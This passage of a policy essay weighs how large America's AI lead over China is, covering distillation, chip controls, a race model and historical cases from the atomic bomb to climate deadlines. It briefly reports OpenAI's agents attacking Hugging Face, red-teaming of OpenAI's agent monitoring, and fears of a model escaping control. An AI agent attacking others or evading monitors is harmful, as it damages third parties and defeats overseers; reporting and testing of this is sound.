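Scott Alexander made a similar calculation in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten in November 2025. He estimated that America could train a model ten times as large as China's best, and that this advantage was worth one to two years. He also estimated that the safety laws under discussion, which mostly required testing and disclosure, would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. That would reduce the advantage from ten times to about 9.8 times, which by his conversion is a loss of three to six days.

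Alexander's argument works well against people who say that any safety rule would lose the race, but it doesn't cover Amodei's later proposals to slow development deliberately. Alexander was more worried about rules for the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI, because he thought China's best chance was to put slightly worse models to work sooner.

### How much Chinese companies learn from American models

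The actual gap is about half of IFP's 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese companies make up the other 6.5 months through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. American companies develop new abilities largely through reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of chips. A company that can collect answers from the resulting models avoids much of that expense.

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek improved its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model. Anthropic says that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against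 U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", the term for cyclists saving energy by riding close behind the leader, because Chinese companies also benefit in other ways. They can buy training data months later at a much lower price, hear which research ideas worked, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects the total benefit is somewhat more than 6.5 months.

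Others think these estimates are too high. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that copied answers give a model a good start in learning to reason, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the campaigns Anthropic described had very mixed effects. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to a better design. IFP had little direct evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise copying.

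Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that he thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. If he is right, a Chinese company could nearly catch up with an American one that had stopped advancing fairly quickly, but would then have to make its own discoveries with far fewer chips.

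### Limits on computing power

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. The first limits what companies put into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to do AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that these limits would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

The reason is that each equal step in ability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last one. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each halving shortens the lead by 3.25 months. The table shows how the lead would eventually shrink if American laboratories gave up computing power and China's stayed the same. Nobody knows how copying would change, so the table includes two assumptions about it.

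| Computing power America keeps | Advantage | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

America would still lead under both assumptions if its companies gave up half their computing power, though that would be an enormous sacrifice for them. If they gave up three-quarters, America could lose its lead.

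If Amodei's proposed waiting period delayed American companies by about two months, as the AI Futures Project estimated, America would keep most of a seven-month lead even if Chinese companies did not slow down. The delay from limits on using AI for research is harder to estimate.

### Holding models back

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep developing models at full speed but test them for longer before releasing them. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company matches it in October. The American company's true lead is nine months, though the public sees only seven. If the American company waited until September to release the model, and the Chinese company still matched it in October, the true lead would still be nine months, but the public would see only one.

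If the Chinese company makes no use of American models, it still catches up in October. The public lead falls to one month, but the true lead is still nine months. If the Chinese company depends completely on the release, it catches up the following April, and the true lead grows to 15 months. Its actual dependence is probably somewhere in between, so delaying the release should preserve or widen the lead in ability.

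An American company that delayed releasing a model would lose sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of them would go to Chinese competitors. Other American companies would also have to wait longer for tools that could find security holes in their software. The delay would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, because a model could go out of control inside its maker's data centre before it was released.

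Companies can also release a model and make it harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect bulk copying. Anthropic says early evidence shows a fall of 90% to 99% in the data that distillers collect, but it expects them to find ways around the new measures. Hiding the reasoning works less well for programming, because customers have to see the code and the commands the model runs, and programming is the ability that matters most for automated AI research.

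### The chip controls of November 2026

The Commerce Department tried to widen the gap directly with a rule that took effect on November 19. Chip suppliers now need a licence to equip foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. In its model, for every 10% of the rented supply that the rule blocks, China's frontier computing power is delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

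The effects of US curbs on overseas computing may already be visible. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu is late with its next flagship model. A person familiar with Moonshot said the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it loses all its foreign computing power. But officials may not enforce the curbs strictly, and the exemption for computing used only for commercial recommendation systems could become a large loophole. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* adds that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia's chips.

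Amodei's main argument for such controls is that they allow more time for caution. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be before they felt comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a stated target, a government can always say that the lead is still too small. Qian argues that many of the people she asked fear Chinese advantages that matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but it can't use that electricity to train models if it lacks the chips.

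### What China is trying to build

A deadline set by a rival also requires that the rival be trying to build AGI first. In 2025, American intelligence agencies concluded that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, according to Just Security. The Spectator Australia's *China's theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping calls AI an "epoch-defining technology". Both are good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but a country can want that without trying to build AGI as fast as possible.

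China's official plans put more weight on using AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that China's "AI Plus" initiative aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services, and that the military has long wanted AI too. The State Council's August 2025 guidelines for the initiative set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and 90% by 2030. That October, the Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, called for China to carry out the initiative in full and take the lead in industrial applications. China can meet these targets with models several months behind the best.

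Beijing has also effectively blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which America had approved for sale, so that Chinese companies would buy domestic ones. This policy makes more sense if China expects a long competition and wants its own supply, since a government that believed the next two years would decide everything would probably take the chips.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than these plans. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, turned to AGI after ChatGPT's success and has said that China will always be a follower if it doesn't become more original. The government could also change its mind. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, found that Chinese leaders seemed mainly interested in particular uses of AI. He warned that if America started a crash programme to build AGI before China, it might provoke China into starting its own.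 A public American warning that superintelligence is a year away might have the same effect.

Chinese critics, such as the experts quoted in Global Times, see the American slowdown proposals as a way to contain China. Amodei's essay gives them some basis for this, since he asks democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". He proposes that America slow down while making sure China stays behind. Chinese officials have also rejected the complaint about copying. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. America will find it difficult to get Chinese cooperation on pace while it tightens these controls, although it could offer to ease them in return.

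### A model of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

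Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone can see that the leader's capability is greater than the runner-up's by an amount *D*. To overtake a leader that has chosen *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety level to just below *s* − *D*. It gains by doing this only if

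*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*) × *s*,

which is the same as *s* > *D* ÷ *e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of *D* ÷ *e*, or 1 if that is smaller, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses 0.2 and there is an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, it chooses 0.5. The same improvement at full enmity would require a lead two and a half times as large.

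More rivals make the race more dangerous because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, and each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, the average lead is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. The average risk of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

Information can also increase the risk. If two teams in the model have full enmity and know nobody's capability, including their own, they both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. When they know both teams' capabilities, a leader that is far ahead can be careful, but close races are more common, and in a close race the leader gives up nearly all its safety. Publishing exactly how far ahead each side is might therefore be harmful. Information about whether a rival is keeping a promise to slow down could instead make an agreement possible,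 but the model doesn't include agreements.

The model also leaves out copying. When the runner-up can copy the leader's work, a leader that goes faster also speeds up the runner-up, so the model probably overstates what a real leader would gain by cutting safety.

### Why a selfish country might not race

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, questions whether the contest is a race. People are building AI as fast as they can, but that doesn't show that going fast is good for them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Each horse might contain treasure or soldiers, and a city learns nothing about what is inside by seeing its neighbours pull.

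Some invented numbers show when she is right. Suppose America values building safe superintelligence first at 100, China doing so at 40, and a catastrophe at 0. If America races, it has a 90% chance of being first, and whoever wins has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. If America slows down, its chance of being first falls to 65%, but its own risk falls to 10%. China's risk stays at 30%. The two policies are worth:

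- racing: 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 40 = 65.8
- slowing down: 0.65 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.35 × 0.7 × 40 = 68.3

America does slightly better by slowing down, even if it considers only its own interests and China promises nothing. But if it values a Chinese victory at 0, racing is worth 63 and slowing down only 58.5. Racing is also better if the slowdown makes American AI only a little safer. Someone who wants to race should therefore be able to say how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with a catastrophe, and how much safer the extra time would make American AI.

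### Whether there is a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute that either country could win. The space race had an obvious end when astronauts landed on the Moon. Military competition in AI has no such end, they argue, unless the leader uses its advantage to conquer or permanently disable the other side, which would be monstrous and could start a nuclear war. A lead is still worth having, but they would weigh it against the risks, as they would a lead in medicines or cars.

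Arbel and Tokson add that AI knowledge leaks quickly, so going faster can help a competitor. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but everyone could see from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades. Those technologies depend on factories and practical skills that are much harder to copy than software.

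The best counterargument is recursive self-improvement. A country with 16 times as many chips could run far more AI researchers and keep its best models inside the laboratory, where competitors cannot query them. Reading papers and copying models' answers might then no longer be enough to close the gap.

Arbel and Tokson answer that returns usually diminish, and that the need for power stations and factories will eventually limit progress. They say China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. They expect a rival to catch up soon after its own AI starts improving itself, unless the returns are exponential. METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic roughly doubled is some evidence against their view in the short run, but it doesn't show how long the acceleration will last. Even if progress eventually levels off, the leader might first have a very large advantage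 for a year or two.

So a lead may matter enormously for a period, even if the competition has no natural end. That is a reason to avoid falling behind, but not to enter that period sooner with AI that nobody can control.

### How long a slowdown the lead could absorb

The table below starts with the seven-month average lead reported by Epoch. In one column, Chinese companies would keep their present pace. In the other, they would be delayed half as much as American companies because they would have less to copy. That share is a guess, though it matches IFP's view that copying halves the lead Chinese companies would otherwise face.

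| Total American delay | Example | Chinese pace unchanged | China delayed half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | A 60-to-90-day wait before using new models for research | America 5 months ahead | America 6 months ahead |
| 6 months | Half speed for a year | America 1 month ahead | America 4 months ahead |
| 12 months | A full stop for a year | China 5 months ahead | America 1 month ahead |
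| 24 months | A full stop for two years | China 17 months ahead | China 5 months ahead |

Testing rules like those Alexander described would hardly affect the lead, and longer waits before release might increase it. A delay of two or three months looks safe under either assumption. Six months is probably acceptable, but it would leave little margin if the narrower estimates of the gap are right. If the lead is four months and China keeps its current pace, China would end up two months ahead. The year or two that Amodei wanted would require much stricter chip controls, strong evidence that Chinese companies would also slow down, or an agreement with China.

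This autumn's events could show which column is closer to the truth. American companies made copying harder at about the same time as their government restricted rented chips, so a wider gap alone won't show which change caused it. Chan told VOA that losing access to American models' answers should mainly delay updates to existing Chinese models, while losing chips should mainly delay new flagships. Researchers could look for those two patterns. They could also compare ByteDance, if it has kept to Zhang's ban, with companies that have similar computing power and still distil.

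The test should use problems that no company has seen, and American evaluators should include unreleased models in it. They could then record how long Chinese companies take to match Claude Fable 5.2. If a company that has lost access to answers from American models but kept its chips matches the model by the summer of 2027, Chinese progress depends less on copying than IFP believes. If it needs until the end of 2027, America has more room to slow down than the seven-month average suggests.

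## Earlier technologies built under a claimed deadline

American fears about Chinese AI have an obvious precedent in the physicists who warned in 1942 that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. Four questions help to compare that project with five later cases in which people claimed that time was short:

- Was the deadline real?
- Did people pursue one path or several?
- Who led?
- Could they change course when the deadline changed?

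Six cases are too few for a general rule, and these six are famous. People remember deadlines that ended in a triumph, a scandal or an enormous bill, and forget the ones that passed quietly. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the share of false deadlines among the six about how often such claims are false. The cases are better evidence of how people choose when they believe they are short of time.

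### The atomic bomb

In July 1941, a British committee codenamed MAUD reported that an atomic bomb could be ready in about two years. It wanted to separate the explosive form of uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes. It dismissed the alternatives, including plutonium.

According to the US Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project, in May 1942 American officials were considering gaseous diffusion, centrifuges, electromagnetic separation, and reactors that make plutonium. They couldn't tell which was best, so they pursued all four. They considered pursuing only electromagnetic separation, until James Conant, the president of Harvard, talked them out of it. In November they dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and decided to build full-scale plants for the other three methods without building pilot plants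 first.

Two of the three bombs that America exploded in 1945 used plutonium, which the British had dismissed. The Americans had rejected the centrifuge, which turned out to be the best way to enrich uranium in the long run and later became the standard method. That was still a sensible decision for people who wanted a bomb within three years.

The army was in charge of the Manhattan Project. Companies such as DuPont and Tennessee Eastman built and ran the plants, but General Leslie Groves and a few senior officials chose the methods and the pace. They had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, and secrecy let them do so with little regard for ordinary politics.

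The leaders of the American atomic bomb project predicted their own progress quite well. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, thought that the first bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, and the first test took place on July 16 of that year. They were much worse at predicting Germany's progress. Restricted Data, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein, quotes a warning from the physicist Arthur Compton in June 1942 that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists knew what American scientists knew and might have started earlier. The Germans did know much the same things, but at about that time Germany decided that a bomb would take more effort than it could spare.

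Better evidence about the German programme arrived slowly and changed little. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the programme was making no real progress. Groves replied that he could not accept this as final while definite possibilities of a German bomb remained. In November 1944, eight months before the American test, investigators in Strasbourg found documents proving that Germany had no bomb, according to the US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Groves's caution was understandable, since a German bomb would have been a catastrophe, but hardly any evidence could have satisfied him before Germany surrendered.

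Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project to stop Hitler from being the only one with a bomb. He left in December 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing 40 years later and didn't claim to remember the exact words. He found that colleagues who shared his doubts stayed mostly out of scientific curiosity. Some feared for their careers, and others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan.

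The argument about Japan set a new deadline, because more people died each month the war continued. But scientists who had wanted a bomb to deter Germany were now building one to use against a country that had none. By then the plants had been built, and it was easier to find a new reason to run them than to close them.

The Americans soon made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, almost four years earlier than American experts had expected, according to Houghton's history of early scientific intelligence. Having overestimated one rival is therefore a poor reason to worry less about the next.

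### The missile gap

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. Many American officials and politicians began to fear a "missile gap", a period in which the Soviet Union would have so many more long-range missiles that it might risk a surprise attack.

In August 1958, American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In June 1961, they thought it had 50 to 100 launchers. By September, satellites had photographed much more of the country, and the agencies lowered their estimate to 10 to 25. The true number seems to have been about four. America had several dozen intercontinental missiles on land at the time, and more missiles on submarines.

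Nobody in Washington knew what Soviet factories were building, so the early estimates were mainly of what they could build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, added to the confusion by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In fact, the first Soviet model was huge, slow to fuel and expensive to base, and he had decided to wait for a better one. The American armed services' own interests also affected the estimates. The air force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest figures, and the army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest.

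The government paid for several missiles at once, including Atlas, Titan, Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris. This was a good hedge because the air force retired Atlas and the first Titans by 1965, but Minuteman and Polaris were much better weapons.

John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that America had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Within weeks of taking office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that this missile gap didn't exist, but the government found it hard to stop building. America went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. In 1967, McNamara admitted that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed such a large arsenal. He also thought the Soviet Union was expanding its forces partly in response. By about 1969, the Soviet Union had as many intercontinental missiles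 as America, and the two countries were in a race that had hardly existed in 1961.

The satellites also allowed the two countries to sign agreements limiting their launchers, beginning in 1972, because each could count the other's.

### Light-water reactors

The navy's hurry also influenced the civilian nuclear power industry, which had much more time. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. In the industry's early years, gas-cooled reactors seemed more likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

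Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, explains the dominance of light water reactors as a case of lock-in. The navy wanted a compact submarine reactor soon, and it developed light water heavily. Its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955. When a market for civilian reactors appeared, light water had a long head start, and by the time other designs were ready, it was too entrenched to displace.

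Public money extended the head start. The government put the navy's reactor chief, Admiral Hyman Rickover, in charge of building the reactor for America's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The station opened in 1957. The Soviet Union and Britain had begun to generate nuclear electricity before then, which worried American officials. The government then subsidised demonstration plants and promoted light-water reactors in Europe. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. American utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967.

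A design with a head start in experience can beat a better one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first light-water plant costs 100, the first gas-cooled plant costs 90, and each doubling of experience with a design cuts its cost by 10%. After three doublings, a light-water plant costs 73. A utility would choose it over a first gas-cooled plant at 90, even though the gas-cooled plant would be cheaper if engineers had the same experience with both.

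Cowan writes that experts considered light water reactors inferior, but it is harder to show that they were inferior than to show how they got their lead. Britain stayed with gas cooling and had serious difficulties. Its Dungeness B station, ordered in 1965, first produced electricity in 1983. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969, while Canada kept a heavy water design and succeeded with it. The alternatives might have done better with the navy's funding.

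The case is also evidence against the idea that the first country to build a technology wins the market. The Soviet Union connected a reactor to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger station in 1956, but the United States captured the world market through years of subsidy and accumulated experience.

### Breeder reactors

A breeder reactor makes more fuel than it uses. Ordinary reactors mainly split uranium-235, which is only 0.7% of natural uranium. A breeder turns the much more common uranium-238 into plutonium and can extract about 100 times as much energy from each kilogram of uranium. Governments wanted breeders because they expected cheap uranium to run out.

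*Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson et al., 2010) explains that this expectation also determined the design. Planners thought the number of nuclear reactors would double every decade indefinitely, so they wanted the type that breeds plutonium fastest. That type needs fast neutrons, which water slows down. Engineers therefore cooled the reactors with liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. Rickover had tried a sodium-cooled reactor for a submarine, and in 1956 he called such reactors expensive, complex, easily shut down by small faults and slow to repair.

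The predicted uranium shortage never came. World nuclear capacity in 2010 was about a tenth of what planners had projected in the early 1970s. Known deposits that could be mined for less than $130 a kilogram held about 5.5 million tons of uranium, enough for 82 years at the 2007 rate of use, and geologists expected to find much more. Even at $130, uranium would account for only about 5% of the cost of electricity from a new light-water reactor. Cochran and colleagues cite a calculation that breeder reactors would break even at a uranium price of $340, but uranium had sold for less than $50 except during two price spikes.

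The forecast was partly self-defeating. In the 1970s, expectations of a nuclear boom drove up the price of uranium, and large stockpiles accumulated. Their owners sold them over the following decades, which helped keep uranium cheap.

Eight industrial countries reported spending about $50 billion, in 2007 dollars, on research into fission and breeders between 1974 and 2007. That figure includes work on other reactors but omits most French spending. France reported $1 billion, although its Superphénix breeder alone cost about $14 billion. The Soviet Union and Russia spent perhaps $12 billion more. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *It's time to give up on breeder reactors* (2010) gives a total of $100 billion over more than 60 years. Between 1986 and 1996, Superphénix, the only commercial-size breeder, generated less than 7% of the electricity it could have produced.

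Seven countries built major breeder reactors, but all of them cooled the reactors with sodium, so the separate programs did not hedge against sodium's problems. Leaks and fires shut down many of the reactors for long periods. The Soviet BN-600 had 27 leaks and 14 sodium fires between 1980 and 1997, and produced power fairly steadily only because its operators kept it running despite them.

America, Britain and Germany eventually gave up on breeder reactors. Elsewhere, supporters began to promote them as a way to destroy long-lived nuclear waste. Japan continued its programme partly because breeders were the ultimate justification for its plants that separate plutonium from used fuel. In the 1970s, advocates expected thousands of breeders by 2010, but by 2010 they were predicting commercial use in about 2050. Countries had meanwhile separated about 250 tons of plutonium that could be used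 in weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from its breeder programme.

The panel consists of arms-control experts who want less plutonium in the world, and one contributor, Gennadi Pshakin, rejected its pessimism about breeders. Russia has since connected a larger breeder to its grid. India also had better reasons to worry about supply than France or America, because other countries restricted nuclear trade with it after its 1974 test. Still, governments planned and paid for this programme, and public control didn't stop them from committing to a bad forecast for decades.

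### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020, the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The urgency was real, as the disease was killing about 3,000 Americans a day by that January.

The programme backed three technologies and two vaccines of each kind:

- messenger RNA, which gives cells instructions for making a piece of the virus (Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna)
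- a harmless virus that delivers similar instructions (AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson)
- a protein from the virus with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response (Novavax and Sanofi–GSK)

No regulator had licensed a messenger RNA vaccine before, but the two in this group were the first to receive American authorisation, in December 2020. Novavax's protein vaccine, which used a more familiar approach, received it in July 2022. If the government had backed only protein vaccines, Americans might have waited another 19 months, though Novavax might have finished sooner with more support. The AstraZeneca and Sanofi–GSK vaccines never received American authorisation.

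The government saved time by paying for stages of work to overlap. Companies began manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and public contracts covered much of the risk. Pfizer declined government money for development but accepted an order for 100 million doses, worth $1.95 billion if regulators authorised the vaccine. Some of the haste was wasteful. In 2021, a contractor in Baltimore spoiled about 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

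The government did not drop the large safety trials to save time. Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 people and Moderna about 30,000. In October 2020, the Food and Drug Administration asked companies to follow at least half of their participants for two months after the last dose. President Trump, who wanted a vaccine before the election on November 3, complained that this would cause delays. The agency kept the requirement, and Pfizer applied for authorization on November 20. Companies met the target for the first doses but missed the target for volume, with about 64 million doses released by the end of January 2021, according to Congress's auditors.

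Operation Warp Speed was only one reason Covid-19 vaccines were developed so quickly. Scientists had worked on messenger RNA for decades, Germany helped to fund BioNTech, and the virus was spreading so fast that the trials produced results quickly. The programme was also easier to reverse than a fleet of nuclear reactors, because the government could stop ordering a vaccine that worked poorly. A candidate that failed in a trial wasted money but did not endanger the whole population.

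### Climate deadlines

Climate campaigners have mostly used urgency to demand public regulation. The "12 years" that newspapers announced in 2018 came from two findings by the United Nations' climate panel. The panel estimated when warming might reach 1.5°C, and it concluded that staying below that level would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. *Threshold, budget and deadline* (Asayama, 2021) describes how a technical statement about emissions came to be seen as a date that would decide the planet's fate. In May 2019, Britain's Parliament declared a climate emergency, and within two months the country had a law requiring net-zero emissions by 2050. The "12 years" slogan may have helped bring this about, but nobody can say how much.

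Asayama and colleagues warned in 2019 that politicians who face a deadline may look for ways to extend it. A government might, for instance, let warming pass 1.5°C and promise to reverse it later by removing carbon dioxide from the air. They also feared that governments would focus on a single number and neglect fairness, and that people would stop believing scientists if the deadline passed without an obvious disaster.

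Several climate deadlines have already passed. Mike Hulme, one of Asayama's co-authors, wrote about a 100-month countdown in *Deadline-ism*. He argued that staying below 2°C did not, in any meaningful sense, stop being likely in the week the countdown ended. In 2017, seven prominent climate figures gave the world three years to meet certain targets. When that deadline expired, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what should happen next. The year 2024 was the first with an average temperature more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level, although the target refers to a longer average. A researcher at University College Cork now works on keeping national plans consistent with 1.5°C "even in an era of overshoot". This looks like the extension that Asayama and colleagues predicted, but it may also be a sensible response to missing a target.

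Defenders of deadlines have good replies. A post on the blog HotWhopper (2019) argues that it is better for scientists to be attacked because the world didn't end than because they let it end, and that near deadlines work better than distant ones. *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?* (Dierickx, 2019) sees little reason to oppose a deadline when climate politics is already built around a temperature target. A reply to Hulme in Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Emergency Hazard* accepts that emergency politics can crowd out concerns such as inequality, but calls the risk worth facing, partly because the world is unlikely to think only about emissions for long.

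Researchers at Utrecht and Oxford calculated a more careful kind of deadline, the last year in which countries could begin strong emissions cuts and still meet a given target. According to the University of Oxford, they found that the date for 1.5°C had already passed unless governments took radical action. This kind of deadline is explicitly conditional, since faster cuts allow a later start. It is also a deadline for starting, whereas "12 years" sounded like the time left before a catastrophe.

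Evidence on whether deadlines motivate people is mixed. James Patterson and colleagues reviewed research on emergency language in 2021. One of them told the University of Sussex that time pressure may lead to inaction, because people become too optimistic or less willing to deal with risk. Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies* also reports their concern that quick fixes may replace lasting changes. They favor using emergency language sparingly.

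Climate policy also shows a drawback of choices that are easy to reverse, which is that countries can abandon them while the danger remains. Under the Paris Agreement, countries share a temperature goal, choose their own methods and can leave. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

### The six cases compared

| Case | Was the deadline real? | Paths | Who led | When the deadline changed |
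|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Reasonable fear in 1942, unfounded by 1944 | Four methods, then three | Army, with company contractors | Work continued with a new target |
| Missile gap | No: about 4 Soviet missiles | Several missiles | Government | The build-up continued |
| Light-water reactors | A naval need, but no fixed date for power stations | Mostly one in America | Navy, then subsidised companies | Other designs struggled to catch up |
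| Breeder reactors | No: uranium stayed plentiful | Seven countries, one coolant | Governments | Some stopped, others found a new purpose |
| Warp Speed | Yes | Six vaccines, three technologies | Government, with companies developing | Government could stop buying |
| Climate | Serious danger, but no cliff in 2030 | One goal, many methods | Governments, under pressure from campaigners | Governments can weaken or leave agreements |

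AI differs from all of these in ways that limit the comparison. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $40 billion in today's money, while private investors are now putting hundreds of billions into AI. Groves could hide his work from nearly everyone, whereas AI companies sell their products to the public but keep their best models to themselves. Satellites could count missile launchers, but they can't show what a model in a data centre can do, so a false claim about a rival's AI might last longer than one about its missiles.

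AI is also much faster to copy than the atomic bomb was. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, whereas DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI did. A lead in AI may therefore be worth less than a lead in nuclear weapons.

None of the six cases tests the industry-led path directly. Companies did much of the building in most of them, but governments paid for the early work, guaranteed the market or set the rules. The closest case is the light-water reactor after 1963, when two manufacturers sold plants at a loss to win customers, but the navy had paid to develop the design.

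## Whether companies can be left in charge, and who should decide

Companies built much of those earlier projects, but governments usually set the pace or the safeguards. AI companies have mostly set their own pace and safeguards. Since 2023 they have published promises about how they would do so, which anyone can compare with what they did next.

### The case for company leadership

The best argument for leaving companies in charge is that nobody else knows enough. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. If specialists found the job that hard, a newly hired government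 inspector would probably do worse.

Companies can also change their practices quickly. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when the tests began. By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every such run for its most capable models. Legislation is usually slower. AI models changed greatly between the time the European Union began drafting its AI Act and the time it passed the law. Companies also already have the money, while a public agency would have to wait for Congress to provide it.

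Many people who want more regulation accept part of this. In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed European policymakers, academics and think-tank staff for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). Of the 22 who answered the first round, 18 thought AI would probably develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up.

But laws don't always take years. A California senator introduced SB 53, a bill on frontier AI, in January 2025, and the governor signed it that September. It took effect in January 2026. SB 53 was a second attempt after the veto of SB 1047 and required less of companies, so its timeline makes legislatures look a little faster than they were. Still, the two attempts together took less than two years.

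The argument from expertise also shows only that companies must do most of the safety work, but leaving them in charge requires that they keep doing it when it becomes expensive.

### What happened to the promises of 2023

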